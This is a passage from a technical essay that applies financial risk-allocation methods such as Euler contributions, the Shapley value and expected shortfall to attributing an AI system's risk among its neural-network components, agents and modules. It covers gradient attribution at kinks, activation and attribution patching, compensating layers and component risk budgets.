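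Past positions matter because Basel's internal models approach sets capital at the larger of the latest risk figure and a multiple of a historical average. In a simplified version with one past figure of 3 and a current figure of 1, capital is the larger of 1 and 1.5 × (3 + 1)/2, which is 3. Adding one unit of risk today raises capital by 0.75, and closing today's position lowers it by 0.75. The remaining 2.25 comes from the past figure, and nothing the firm does today can remove it. If the charges must sum to 3, an accountant has to assign this part to somebody. The same problem would arise for an AI module whose risk score is an average over past months, because repairing the module would lower its score only gradually.

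Choosing a hedge requires a ranking of possible trades, not a split of the total. Under the kink rule, halving either trade leaves the total at 1, but cutting both by a quarter lowers it to 0.75. No division of the original total between the two trades shows this.

### When software resolves one tie in several ways

Capital models and neural networks calculate their totals in steps, and one step often feeds several later ones. Sui and Tang give a small example of how this can go wrong. Let g = max(w₁, w₂), and let the total be 2g − g, which equals g. At (1, 1), a program that works backwards through the calculation might use the slopes (1, 0) for the first g and (0, 1) for the second. The result is 2 × (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (2, −1).

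These contributions sum to 1, as they should, but they lie outside the Clarke set. The second trade receives a credit of 1, although raising it never lowers the total. The two choices contradict each other because w₁ cannot be both larger and smaller than w₂. Sui and Tang therefore accept a combination of choices only if one small change to the whole portfolio could produce all of them.

Neural-network software is prone to the same error. It computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to one operation at a time and uses a preset slope at each kink. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, note that the widely used packages PyTorch and TensorFlow set ReLU's slope at zero to 0. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1, but at x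 = 0 the software returns 0. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) gives an example with a real kink, 2 ReLU(x) − ⅓ ReLU(−x). Its Clarke set at zero runs from ⅓ to 2, but the software again returns 0.

At a kink, automatic differentiation can assign a module's entire risk to the wrong module. The expression b + ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a) always equals a, so b has no effect on it. At (1, 1), both ReLUs have an input of zero. Automatic differentiation uses a slope of 0 for each and returns the gradient (0, 1). Gradient × input then assigns 0 to a and the whole total of 1 to b. A completeness check would not catch this error. In a ReLU network without biases, a neuron at its kink has zero input and zero output. Any slope times zero is zero, so the contributions add up to the total whichever slope the software uses.

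The split also depends on how a programmer writes the function. PyTorch's documentation prescribes the shortest available slope vector for an operation that is convex near the kink. PyTorch's built-in maximum therefore gives half the gradient to each tied input, according to an answer in the forum thread *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions*. The maximum can also be written as a + ReLU(b − a), which gives the whole gradient to a at a tie, or as b + ReLU(a − b), which gives it all to b. PyTorch's own minimum functions also differ, according to the thread *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim*. Taking the minimum along one dimension of a table sends the whole gradient to a single entry, while amin passes it to all tied entries. Gradient × input therefore violates implementation invariance at ties, though it satisfies this axiom elsewhere.

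Lee and colleagues prove that, in networks with a separate bias for every neuron, automatic differentiation returns the correct derivative wherever one exists and an element of the Clarke set everywhere else. This result covers derivatives with respect to the weights and biases, which training uses. Attribution uses derivatives with respect to the inputs, and these can still be wrong. For example, if both biases in ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(−x + b₂) are zero, the software returns 0 instead of 1 for the derivative with respect to x at x = 0.

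### How much kinks matter in practice

Exact ties inside a network are rare. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) puts the chance that a ReLU receives exactly zero at practically nil. For a network with biases, a million ReLUs and 32-bit numbers, Lee and colleagues' bound implies that the network has a kink at no more than about one in 4,300 possible weight settings. Ties are more common when inputs are coarse. If two modules give independent whole-number scores from 1 to 10, each equally likely, they tie in a tenth of cases.

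Near-ties are a more common problem. With the maximum, the first module receives the entire charge at (1.01, 1) and none at (1, 1.01), so a 1 per cent measurement error can move the whole charge from one module to the other. Averaging over many cases helps, because cases just to one side of the kink tend to balance those just to the other.

Expected shortfall also has kinks, because two outcomes can tie for the last place in the tail. In the earlier portfolio of 100 equally likely outcomes, the fifth worst costs 10 million, of which motor loses 7 million and property 3 million. Suppose the sixth worst also costs 10 million, with 9 million from motor and 1 million from property. Expected shortfall at 95 per cent is still 20 million, and motor's contribution can be anything from 6 to 6.4 million. Value-at-Risk is now 10 million, and motor's contribution to it can be anything from 7 to 9 million.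 The range is narrower for expected shortfall because the tied outcome is only one of the five averaged.

Such ties are rare when losses vary continuously, but contracts that cap losses can produce many at once. Suppose ten of the 100 outcomes reach a limit of 5 million, five through motor alone and five through property alone, and no outcome is worse. Expected shortfall is 5 million, and any five of the ten outcomes can make up the tail. Motor's share can then be anything from zero to 100 per cent. The firm should report this range, since a single figure would only reflect how its software sorts equal losses.

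### Thresholds and routing

An AI system can have a jump wherever a continuous score leads to a discrete decision. A filter may block payments with a fraud score above 0.9, or an agent may choose whichever of two tools scores higher. Many large language models contain expert sub-networks and a router that scores them for each piece of text, activating only the highest-scoring ones. If two experts' scores are almost equal, a tiny change in the input can replace one with the other, which usually makes the output jump.

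The conditional switch above is a simple network of this kind. One expert computes 2w₁ + w₂, the other computes w₁ + w₂, and the router chooses between them by comparing w₁ with w₂. Away from the tie, gradient × input works normally. At (1, 1.01), it gives contributions of 1 and 1.01, which sum to the output of 2.01. But it treats the router's choice as fixed. If w₂ fell by 2 per cent, the router would switch to the other expert and the output would rise to about 2.99.

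A single case rarely lies exactly on a kink or a jump, but the two differ when a firm averages over many cases. Suppose a module's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the firm loses 10 whenever the score exceeds 1.5. This happens in a quarter of cases, so the expected loss is 2.5. The loss is flat on either side of the threshold, so gradient × input is zero in each case. But if every score rises by 1 per cent, more cases cross the threshold and the expected loss rises to about 2.57. The true Euler contribution is 7.5, whereas averaging gradient × input over all cases gives zero.

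A kink does not affect the average gradient if the cases exactly on it have zero probability, since only those cases lack a gradient. But averaging gradients misses the effect of cases near a jump, which can be part or all of the total effect. The tail-weighted gradient formula for expected shortfall has the same weakness, so it can be badly wrong for a system with thresholds or routing even when every individual gradient looks normal.

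The firm can estimate the missing effect by raising one module's scores slightly and rerunning every case. The estimate is noisy because few cases cross the threshold. With 10,000 cases in the example, an increase of 1 per cent moves about 74 cases across, and the standard error is about 12 per cent of that count.

The path integral can also miss jumps. For a score of 2, the path from zero crosses the threshold at 1.5. The slope is zero on both sides, so Integrated Gradients assigns nothing to the module, although the loss is 10. A numerical approximation would reveal the omission, because its attributions would sum to zero instead of 10.

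### Smoothing

For contributions to Value-at-Risk, Tasche recommends kernel smoothing, which averages over a band of scenarios and gives more weight to those closer to the quantile. In the example with two tied outcomes of 10 million, a firm might give each a weight of 40 per cent and give 20 per cent to the next worse outcome, in which motor loses 4 million and property 8 million. Motor then contributes 7.2 million and property 3.2 million. The tie no longer matters much, but the contributions sum to 10.4 million instead of 10 million, so the firm has to rescale them.

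Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU in a network with softplus, ln(1 + exp(αz))/α, a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as α grows. They prove that the Integrated Gradients attributions of the smoothed network approach those of the original if almost none of the path lies on kinks. For the maximum at (1, 1), the path violates this condition, but the smoothed version still gives the sensible split of 1/2 each. With three tied inputs, it gives 1/3 each, whereas applying PyTorch's built-in maximum twice, first to two inputs and then to the result and the third, gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

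The condition is still necessary. The function ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(x) is zero everywhere, but its softplus version has slope −1/6 at x = 0 for every α. Softplus also adds a small offset. With α = 10, the smoothed maximum at (1, 1) is about 1.07, while gradient × input still sums to 1.

Smoothing a jump is much worse. Sui and Tang object that it replaces the actual rule with one whose gradient does not describe the firm's capital. Suppose a logistic curve with a scale of 0.01 phases in the conditional switch's surcharge as w₁ − w₂ rises from about −0.05 to 0.05. At (1, 1) half the surcharge applies, so the total is 2.5 instead of 3. The curve's slope there is 25, which gives contributions of 26.5 and −24. If the firm makes the transition ten times narrower to follow the rule more closely, the contributions become 251.5 and −249.

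### Choosing one slope from the set

Another approach keeps the original function and selects one element from the set of slopes, which is called the subdifferential when the function is convex. In 2018, Francesca Centrone and Emanuela Rosazza Gianin used this approach to extend the Aumann–Shapley rule to non-differentiable coherent and convex risk measures. Sui and Tang apply the idea to non-convex rules through the Clarke set, usually choosing its shortest vector. If the total is homogeneous of degree 1, the Clarke set is the same at every point on the path from zero, so the path integral equals the Euler contributions when both use the same choice.

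Choosing the shortest vector is convenient, but the result depends on the units. Suppose a bank counts the second trade in half-units, so that the rule max(w₁, w₂) becomes max(x₁, x₂/2) and the portfolio (1, 1) becomes (1, 2). The two neighbouring gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1/2), and their shortest mixture is (0.2, 0.4). Multiplying by the exposures gives contributions of 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0.5 each, although the portfolio has not changed. A selection rule for capital charges should at least give the same charges in any units, so the bank would need to fix the units in advance or choose the vector another way.

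### The Shapley value and its cost

The Shapley value does not need a slope, because it averages the increase from adding each module over all possible orders. In any order, the increases sum to the full total minus the total without modules, so the averages do too, even with kinks, offsets or jumps. The method fails only if the total is undefined for some combination. Sui and Tang found such cases in SIMM, where the formula takes a square root. In one example, the number under the root is 2.5 for the whole portfolio but −1.5 when one of the four positions is missing. A network returns a figure for any combination, but the figure may be unreliable if the training data included nothing similar.

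The main drawback, as in Chen's model with thirteen inputs, is that the number of evaluations doubles with each added module. Twenty modules have 1,048,576 combinations. If each evaluation computes an expected shortfall over 10,000 cases, evaluating every combination takes about 10.5 billion runs of the network. At the 95 per cent level, the gradient formula needs only 10,000 runs and 500 gradients.

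Scaringi and Bianchetti conclude from tests on market-risk portfolios that the Shapley value is feasible for tens of business units, provided the bank samples random orders of the units when there are many. With sampling, the computation grows linearly with the number of units instead of exponentially. For 20 modules, 1,000 random orders need at most 20,000 evaluations of expected shortfall, about a fiftieth of what the exact calculation needs. If a module's effect varies between orders with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the total, the standard error of its share is about 0.3 percentage points. The modules' effects in each order sum exactly to the total, so the estimated shares do too, however few orders the bank samples.

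*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) combines the Shapley value with the path integral. It divides the change in each input into m small steps and treats every step as a separate player. For x₁x₂², with both inputs rising from 0 to 1 and m = 50, it attributes 0.333 to x₁ and 0.667 to x₂, which matches Integrated Gradients to three decimal places. The ordinary Shapley value attributes 0.5 to each input.

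With k interacting inputs and m steps each, a direct calculation takes about km × 2ᵏᵐ operations, which quickly becomes impractical. The total depends only on how many steps each input has taken, so grouping combinations with the same step counts reduces the number of operations to k(m + 1)ᵏ. For three inputs with ten steps each, that is 3,993 operations instead of about 32 billion. Belahcen and Mussard consider the exact method practical for up to six inputs. For an image with 109 changed pixels, they sampled 200 random orders instead.

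They suggest starting with 5 steps for regressions and 10 for boosted decision trees, whose outputs jump at thresholds, and adding steps until the attributions stop changing. They prove convergence only for smooth functions, and if the function has a jump, the attributions may never converge. For the conditional switch at (1, 1), one step per trade gives the usual Shapley values of 2 and 1. Ten steps give 2.92 and 0.08, and fifty give 4.64 and −1.64.

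With many small steps, the two trades grow almost in parallel, and a typical order crosses the line w₁ = w₂ several times. Each crossing in one direction adds the surcharge and assigns it to the first trade, and each crossing back removes it and credits the second. The number of crossings grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the charges grow without limit. Treating each module as a single player, either present or absent, is therefore safer for a system that routes inputs by comparing modules' scores.

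## Layers, heads and neurons: scaling a component against removing it

A firm adds up the results of its business lines, but each layer of a network transforms the output of the layer before it, so the network's output is not a sum of the layers' outputs. Euler contributions therefore lose some of their meaning inside a network, and scaling a component slightly can have a very different effect from removing it.

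### Contributions in series

The simplest chain is f = w₂ × w₁ × x. With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and x = 1, the output is 6. Multiplying each weight by the derivative of f with respect to that weight gives a contribution of 2 × 3 = 6 for w₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 for w₂. The contributions sum to 12, twice the output, because f has degree 2 in its weights. In a chain of ten weights, each contribution would equal the output, so they would sum to ten times the output.

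Each 6 is correct as a sensitivity, because cutting either weight by 1 per cent lowers the output by 1 per cent. Setting either weight to zero removes the whole output.

Agents that work in a chain have the same problem. Suppose one agent drafts 200 faulty payments a month, and a second agent reviews them and misses 10 per cent. Twenty faulty payments go out, and each agent has an Euler contribution of 20. Dividing by the degree gives each agent 10, as does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. But both methods would give the same equal split if the first agent drafted 2,000 faulty payments and the second missed only 1 per cent, so the split doesn't measure how well either agent performs.

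### Why every layer receives the same total

Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, prove that this happens in a large class of networks. They study pruning, the deletion of weights to make a network smaller. Each score they analyse is a weight times the derivative of some function of the output with respect to that weight. If that function is the output itself, the score is the weight's Euler contribution.

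Their first theorem concerns a single neuron. Let z be the neuron's weighted input sum, including its bias, and φ(z) its activation. The contributions of the incoming weights and the bias sum to z × ∂F/∂z, and those of the outgoing weights sum to φ(z) × ∂F/∂φ(z). By the chain rule, the first sum equals z × φ′(z) × ∂F/∂φ(z). For a ReLU, z × φ′(z) equals φ(z), so the two sums are equal.

Repeating this step from neuron to neuron gives the second theorem. Any set of weights that exactly separates the inputs from the output receives the same total. "Exactly" means that the separation needs every weight in the set. The earlier bias-free network, ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), outputs 7 at (3, 1) and has several such sets.

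| Cut | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| The two inputs | 6 and 1 | 7 |
| The four first-layer weights | 3, 2, 3 and −1 | 7 |
| The two output weights | 5 and 2 | 7 |
| The first neuron's incoming weights and the second neuron's output weight | 3, 2 and 2 | 7 |

If the network has biases, the total consists of one layer's weights plus the biases of that layer and all later ones.

Each layer of such a network receives 7, so a split among the layers does not show which layer matters. Averaging over the worst cases does not change this, because every layer's contributions then sum to the same expected shortfall. A split within one layer can be informative. Here the first neuron contributes 5 and the second 2, and deleting the first lowers the output by 5.

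Comparing components from different layers is also misleading. If one layer has 100 weights and another has 10,000, their average contributions in this example would be 0.07 and 0.0007. An algorithm that deletes the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network tends to empty the largest layer first, which cuts the inputs off from the output. Tanaka and colleagues observed this "layer-collapse" in image classifiers pruned before training. To avoid it, they use non-negative scores and delete weights in 100 rounds, recalculating the scores each time so that the surviving weights in a shrinking layer score higher. A firm that ranked components from layers of different widths by their contributions would similarly conclude that the widest layer is the safest.

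Treating all layers alike does not solve the problem either. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) deleted 80 per cent of the weights in each layer of a small network that recognises 34 types of internet traffic, most of them attacks. This left 38 of the 192 weights in the first layer. The network's F1 score, an accuracy measure averaged equally across traffic types, fell from 0.542 to 0.271. Sparing the first layer's weights, which made up 0.7 per cent of those eligible for deletion, reduced the drop to 0.013.

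Skip connections in language models add each layer's output to a running total called the residual stream. Suppose the stream starts at 1, the first layer adds twice what it receives, and the second adds three times what it receives. The stream grows from 1 to 3 and then to 12. Of the final 12, 1 bypasses both layers, 2 passes only through the first, 3 only through the second, and 6 through both. The layers' contributions are 2 + 6 = 8 and 3 + 6 = 9. The contributions now differ, which helps somewhat, but both include the same 6.

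### Conductance

Integrated Gradients can divide the output among neurons as well as inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 and called a neuron's share its conductance. Lundstrom and colleagues set out the formulas by splitting a network F at a hidden layer, so that H computes the layer's activations from the inputs and G computes the output from those activations. The part of the output that flows from input i through neuron j is

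IGᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂Hⱼ × ∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ dα,

with both derivatives taken along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Adding these amounts over all neurons in the layer gives the ordinary attribution to input i, and adding them over all inputs gives the conductance of neuron j.

The example network with a bias of −1 in its second neuron outputs 6 at (3, 1). The flows below use a baseline of zero.

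| | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First module | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Second module | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The second neuron switches on halfway along the path, which halves its column. The conductances in any layer that forms a complete cut sum to F(x) − F(x′), so their totals cannot be used to rank such layers either. In a ReLU network without biases, all activations grow in proportion to the input along the path from zero, so conductance equals gradient × activation.

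In other networks, a neuron's activation may rise and fall along the path, so a neuron that is inactive at the actual input can still have a nonzero conductance. Suppose one activation, h, rises steadily from 0 to 1 by the halfway point and then falls steadily back to 0, while another, k, rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the whole path. If the output is ReLU(h + k − 1), it is zero at both ends of the path, but the conductances are −2/3 for h and 2/3 for k. Setting h to zero at the actual input would change nothing, since it is already zero there.

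Lundstrom and colleagues tested conductance by deleting neurons from ResNet-152, an image classifier. In a convolutional layer, the network's accuracy collapsed quickly when they deleted the neurons with the highest average conductance first. Accuracy held up better when they started with the lowest-conductance neurons than when they deleted neurons at random. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference.

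They also used a photograph of two traffic lights. They ranked the neurons of a convolutional layer by how much they contributed to the attribution of the right-hand light, and deleted the top 1 per cent. The attributions moved to the left-hand light, but the network's confidence rose slightly, from 98.1 to 99.6 per cent. The deleted neurons had responded to the right-hand light, but the size of their contribution did not predict how deleting them would affect the network's confidence.

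### Activation patching and attribution patching

Researchers use activation patching to directly measure the effect of replacing a component's activation. They run a model on two inputs that differ in one detail and copy the component's activation from one run into the other. The later layers recompute, and the change in the output is the component's effect.

A common test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In a second version Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". If inserting one attention head's activation from the second version into the model's run on the first moves the prediction towards "John", the head carries information about who gave the bag.

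This needs a separate run for every component. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) describes a gradient approximation that needs only two forward runs and one backward run for all of them. If a is a component's activation and a′ its replacement, the estimated effect is

(a′ − a) × ∂F/∂a,

summed over the numbers that make up the activation. With a replacement of zero, this is the component's gradient × activation with the sign reversed. Accuracy tests of attribution patching are therefore close relatives of the question whether Euler contributions predict removal effects, although most of them use another input's activation instead of zero.

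Nanda estimated that the approximation would test every head at every position of a 100-token text in GPT-2 XL about 30,000 times faster. It worked decently for small activations, such as the output of one head, and badly for the whole residual stream. Estimates for the heads in one layer sum to the estimate for that layer's attention output, but estimates from different layers do not sum in this way, for the same reason as in the residual stream example. Nanda recommended using the method to find candidates for exact testing.

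Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways that attribution patching can make important components look unimportant, and proposed a corrected version. One is saturated attention, where a head gives nearly all its weight to one position. Suppose another position has a weight of 0.001 and a patch raises its score by 6.9. Extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a new weight of about 0.008, but the true one is about 0.5. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small weight α becomes large only after its score has changed by about log(1/α).

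### How well the approximation predicts the effect

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the two methods on 14 combinations of model and task. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks are the John and Mary task, producing a larger number, and recalling a fact.

| Model | John and Mary | Larger number | Fact |
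|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% |

The error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. Errors of 40 to 70 per cent on facts are too large to treat the estimates as amounts, though they may still be useful for ranking.

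Zhang and Wang trace the error to curvature, the change in slope between a and a′. For x², going from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the slope at 1 predicts a fall of 2. Adding half the second derivative times the squared step corrects this exactly. In a network, most of the curvature comes from the layers after the component. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the total curvature, and a correction based on the activation function alone produced errors above 750 per cent. This fits Baroni and colleagues' finding that removing normalisation did not make attribution patching more accurate.

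Correcting for the full network's curvature reduced the error for Gemma-2-2B on the number task from 7.4 to 0.6 per cent. It helped much less on facts, where errors of 32 to 64 per cent remained even when Zhang and Wang split the change into five steps and corrected each one. They also tried Integrated Gradients from a to a′, which should be exact apart from numerical error. For the three smaller models with a factual task, ten steps of this method left almost the same errors as the five-step correction. Something other than curvature must explain most of the error on facts, unless the output changes too abruptly for ten steps to capture.

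Gradient attribution is more reliable for ranking components than for estimating the size of their effects. On GPT-2 and the John and Mary task, attribution patching identified 95 per cent of the 20 most important heads. One head that it missed ranks 7th by measured effect but 27th by estimated effect, and the estimate is less than a quarter of the true value. A firm that took exact measurements only for the 20 heads with the highest estimates would not have tested this one.

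The errors are also systematic. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error in a test on GPT-2. Within one text, many components' errors have the same sign, and a component's error tends to recur from text to text. If a firm used average gradients over its worst cases to predict what removing a component would save, a larger sample would therefore make the prediction more precise but would not remove this recurring error.

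Their method uses these patterns to correct the estimates. It measures a small sample of components exactly, adds the sample's median error to all unmeasured estimates, and uses the rest of the budget to measure the components with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer on neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same time to measure only the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the improvement was 14 to 18 per cent. For averages over many texts, a correction learned from earlier texts reduced the error on facts by 75 to 79 per cent in two models but increased the error by 52 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on the John and Mary task.

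Agreement varies just as much outside language models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Weight Patching* (2026) replaces a component's weights instead of its activations. The gradient and exact versions of this method share about two thirds of their top 20 heads.

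Gradients that predict removal effects in one model may not predict them in another, so a firm has to measure these effects exactly for a sample of components in its own model. The sample should include some components with low gradient estimates, because the failures that Kramár and colleagues describe are most likely to occur among them.

### Redundant components

Sometimes the gradient predicts the effect of removing a component exactly, but neither is useful. Suppose two agents can each leak a company's entire customer database. Let a and b be the fractions they can leak. If they leak different records as far as possible, the total fraction leaked is min(1, a + b), which is 1 at (1, 1).

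| | First agent | Second agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Slightly reducing either agent's access or disconnecting one agent doesn't change the leak, but disconnecting both prevents it entirely. Integrated Gradients gives each agent one half, because the leak grows with slope 1 in each agent's access over the first half of the path from (0, 0) and stays flat over the second half. The Shapley value also gives each agent one half, since whichever agent is connected first adds the whole leak.

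The equal split correctly shows that the agents matter, but it could mislead a manager into expecting that disconnecting one would save half the loss. Only removing both reveals their joint effect. Testing all pairs is feasible for a few dozen agents, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs, and if three heads were redundant with one another, removing any two of them would show no effect.

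Replacing an activation can reveal components that deletion misses. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some networks, replacing any one of several components flips a decision, while deleting any one of them does not. For example, two components might each contribute −0.5 to a score whose sign determines the decision. Setting one to zero leaves a score of −0.5, so the decision doesn't change. Replacing it with its activation on another input, say +1, gives a score of +0.5 and reverses the decision.

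### Later layers that compensate

Two components can also be redundant because one changes its output when the other is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This was surprising because it happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts.

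If a later component compensates in proportion to an earlier component's output, gradient × activation still equals the effect of removing the earlier component. Suppose a head adds 1 to the residual stream and a later layer always subtracts 40 per cent of what the head adds. The gradient includes the later layer's response, so gradient × activation is 0.6, and removing the head also lowers the output by 0.6. The head's direct output of 1 overstates this loss. Gradient × activation and the removal effect differ only if the later layer's response is not proportional, for example if it acts only once the head has failed completely.

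Recent experiments suggest that the response is close to proportional for ordinary changes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, on a scale where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The pattern developed during training. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show it.

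Patrawala and colleagues then multiplied one layer's output by factors between 0 and 2. The next layer's opposition to that output grew almost linearly with the factor. When they removed the output completely, the next layer in some cases switched from opposing the missing contribution to supplying part of it. They caution that such extreme factors put the model in states that never occur in normal use, and that the switch may have a different cause.

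Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is not a reaction to damage. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. They varied the signal in these core neurons from its normal value for a true statement to its value for the matching false statement, and measured how later components' contributions changed.

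For 68 of the 81 later components tested, the contribution had a reliable linear relationship with the signal. The fitted lines also predicted contributions at signal strengths not used in the fit, with a typical error of 9 per cent of each component's range. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights, which oppose the core neurons even in normal operation. In Gemma-2-9B, one counterweight's contribution rose from −2.1 to 3.9 as the core signal weakened and then reversed. An experimenter who saw only the contribution before and after a deletion might conclude that the neuron had started compensating for the deletion.

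A counterweight resembles a hedge. The insurance line with a correlation of −0.9 to the other line receives a credit of 0.98 while both are in the portfolio. If the other line is removed, the first has a risk of 3, even though the line itself has not changed. A neuron's negative contribution likewise depends on what the neuron currently offsets, so a firm should not treat it as a lasting property of the neuron.

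These results have limits. Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task and chose components whose effect on words such as "true" and "false" they could read from the weights. The lines flattened outside the range between the two statements. Models also do not always recover from damage. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. Later layers often restored accuracy, but in one model, TabPFN(2.5), damage to the early layers usually persisted.

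### Whether 90 per cent of a head ever occurs

An insurer that keeps 90 per cent of its motor business is still an ordinary insurer, but a network that keeps 90 per cent of an attention head's output may not behave like an ordinary network. Suppose one number in the head's output averages 10 across many texts. If it usually varies between 8 and 12, multiplying it by 0.9 gives 9, which is a normal value. If it varies only between 9.8 and 10.2, a value of 9 never normally occurs, so later layers were never trained to respond to it.

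The derivative is not a problem, since it needs only a tiny change. Multiplying it by the full 10 is doubtful, because that makes zero the baseline and the head never outputs anything close to zero.

Removing a component raises the same question more sharply, because the experimenter has to replace its activation with something, usually zero, its average over many inputs, or its activation on another input. Ahmad and colleagues place all of these on one scale, where +1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on the matching opposite input, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement, 3 for the matching false one, and 4.5 on average over a collection of texts. For the true statement, the average is then at +0.5 on the scale, and an activation of zero is at −4.

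| Replacement | Activation | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 |
| Average over the collection | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 4 | 0 |
| Activation for the false statement | 3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

In this example, setting the activation to the average removes only half of the signal that separates true from false, while setting it to zero reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. The strength also varies from pair to pair. If the two activations were 5 and 4.8, zero would be at −49. So two researchers who both say they removed the neuron may have done very different things to the model. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, examined such choices systematically because researchers had reached little consensus on them.

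Zero is easier to defend as a replacement value for some components than for others. Lundstrom and colleagues set neurons to zero in ResNet-152 because a ReLU outputs zero when it does not detect its feature. Another option is to use the component's activation on a different input, which is a value it really produces and helps show which components carry the difference between the two inputs. This can still create an unnatural combination of activations, because the rest of the network is processing the original input.

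The measured effect also depends on which other parts of the network the experimenter updates. In Biswas's traffic classifier, pruning the first layer left a normalisation layer with outdated averages. Recalculating these averages, which needs only one pass over unlabelled data and changes no weights, reduced the drop in F1 from 0.271 to 0.039. Most of the original drop therefore came from the outdated averages.

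For an agent, the firm can base the replacement on what it would actually do without that agent. In the payments example, the reviewing agent misses 10 per cent of 200 faulty payments, so 20 go out. If the firm removes the reviewer and blocks all payments, none go out, and the removal effect is 20. If it removes the reviewer and lets payments through unchecked, all 200 go out, and the removal effect is −180. If it hires a human reviewer who misses 5 per cent, 10 go out, and the removal effect is 10. The agent's Euler contribution of 20 equals the removal effect only when all payments are blocked, which is the option a firm is least likely to choose.

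## Risk budgets for AI components, agents and actions

A few papers from 2026 propose ways to divide an AI system's risk among its components or actions. They differ in what they treat as a part, and none yet has the loss data that an insurer would use to set a charge.

### A budget for each component

In CENTRY, the design by Banerjee and Raju in which a trained monitor rates a system's datasets, hardware and models, system risk R is expected harm, and

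R ≈ R_D + R_H + R_M.

The firm sets a maximum risk for each of three components, and the total budget B is the sum of these maximums. Suppose the budgets are 4, 3 and 3 million, and the component risks are 6, 2 and 1 million. The total risk of 9 million is within the total budget of 10 million, but the datasets, the first component, exceed their own budget by 2 million. Banerjee and Raju therefore note that staying within the total budget is necessary but not sufficient for every component to stay within its own, since unused budget in one component can offset an excess in another.

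Meeting every component budget does not guarantee that the system stays within its total budget either, because the split is only approximate. If the component risks are 3.5, 2.8 and 2.7 million, they sum to 9 million, but the system's risk might be 10.5 million because a poisoned dataset does more harm in a model with wide permissions. Banerjee and Raju require any positive error to fit within the budget too. Here the firm would have to reserve 1.5 million of its 10 million for the error, leaving 8.5 million for the components. The monitor never observes R, so the firm also has to estimate the reserve.

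A separate theorem in CENTRY comes closer to full allocation. It applies the Euler rule to the component ratings, assuming that total risk is smooth and homogeneous of degree 1. Banerjee and Raju describe homogeneity as a modelling assumption, not a universal property of AI risk. Homogeneity is also hard to reconcile with ratings that run from 0 to 1, which have the same scaling problem as probabilities.

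The theorem has an optional condition, submodularity, under which raising one rating never increases the effect of raising another. Together with homogeneity, this condition keeps every charge within stand-alone risk. Let Hᵢⱼ be the second derivatives of the total and ρᵢ the ratings. The first derivatives do not change when all ratings grow in proportion, so Σⱼ ρⱼHᵢⱼ = 0 for each i. For any direction v, it follows that

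Σᵢⱼ vᵢvⱼHᵢⱼ = −½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ ρᵢρⱼHᵢⱼ (vᵢ/ρᵢ − vⱼ/ρⱼ)².

Submodularity makes every Hᵢⱼ with i ≠ j zero or negative, so the right side is never negative and the total is convex. The condition has the same drawback as convex networks, because it rules out the case where a poisoned dataset becomes more dangerous in a model with wide permissions.

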